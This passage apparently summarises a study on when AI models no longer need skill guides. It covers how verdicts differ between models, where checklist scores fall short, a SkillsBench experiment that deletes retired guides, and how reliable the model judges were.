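The researchers advise writing the extra tasks in one batch. In a pilot with 40 guides, average scores on two pairs of tasks correlated at 0.549 when all the tasks came from the same batch and at 0.285 when the pairs came from different batches. But scores within a batch may agree partly because the tasks resemble each other, in which case the higher correlation overstates how well a score would hold up on a task somebody else wrote.

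### Other models and missing parts

A verdict about one model does not reliably apply to another. Any two of the four models had different verdicts for 14% to 23% of the guides, and at least two of the four differed for 37%. Chance differences between runs changed a model's own verdict for only 5% to 9% of guides, so chance does not explain most of the disagreement between models. Differences in overall strength also explain little of it. They accounted for 0.4% of the variation in unaided scores, while 15% came from particular models being better or worse at particular skills. When a rule retired guides for one model, another model still needed 19% to 32% of them.

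A high score also doesn't guarantee that the model has every part of a skill. A typical checklist had eight items left after the screening. A model that always passes seven and always fails the eighth scores 0.875, so the library would retire the guide even though it covers the item the model fails. Requiring a perfect score would reduce the share of guides retired from 26.4% to 11.8%.

Some items are also too easy, even in tasks that pass the validity check. All four models passed 10% of the items every time without the guide. Such items raise the score without testing what the guide adds. For example, a guide may tell programmers to avoid a catch-all data type that the model would have avoided anyway.

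### Removing the guides

To measure how much retiring guides hurts performance, Wang, Yao and colleagues used SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with their own guides. They wrote a separate test for each guide and kept the 59 tests that passed the validity check and didn't reveal answers. They retired 18 of the 59 guides under the unaided rule, deleted them, and ran the model on the benchmark again.

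After 18 guides were retired, the average score over 81 benchmark tasks rose by 0.2 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 2.7. Deleting every guide lowered the average by 19.1 points, so the benchmark can detect the loss of guides that the model needs. However, only 17 of the 81 tasks had used any of the retired guides, so the results are consistent with a loss of up to about 11 points on those tasks.

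The test also didn't show that the unaided rule is better than the gain rule. The gain rule retired 31 guides, and deleting them lowered the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. But its reasons for retiring guides were much worse than the unaided rule's. In 28 of the 31 cases, no run had passed every checklist item, with or without the guide. The rule counted only complete passes, so it compared two success rates of zero. On average, the model passed a little over half of the relevant items in these tests by itself, and the guide still raised its score.

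### Judges, tasks and what the verdict means

Qwen3.6-27B was both the main model under test and the judge of every run. A DeepSeek model regraded 444 of the unaided runs and gave the same verdict on 91.4% of them, with disagreements split almost equally in both directions, which is good evidence that the judge didn't favour its own work. But when Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 99 items from borderline cases, it found no support for 9% of the full marks it could check. The researchers estimate that such mistakes raise borderline scores by about 0.1, enough to turn a 0.7 into a 0.8. A longer checklist wouldn't fix this, because adding items does nothing about a judge's bias towards a particular system, and only adding judges does (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026).

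The tasks are also unusual because an AI model wrote all of them, and the researchers dropped 859 of the original 3,000 guides because Qwen3.6-27B found their tasks too easy. Those were the guides the model was most likely to have internalised. Correcting for their removal lowers the estimated share of guides whose tasks the model fails either way from 8.6% to 7.0%. All four models are open-weight, and the strongest closed models may need fewer of the guides.

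A skill counts as internalised regardless of how the model acquired it, and the researchers didn't examine how any of the models had learned. The verdict means only that the model no longer needs the guide, which is enough reason for a library to stop offering it.
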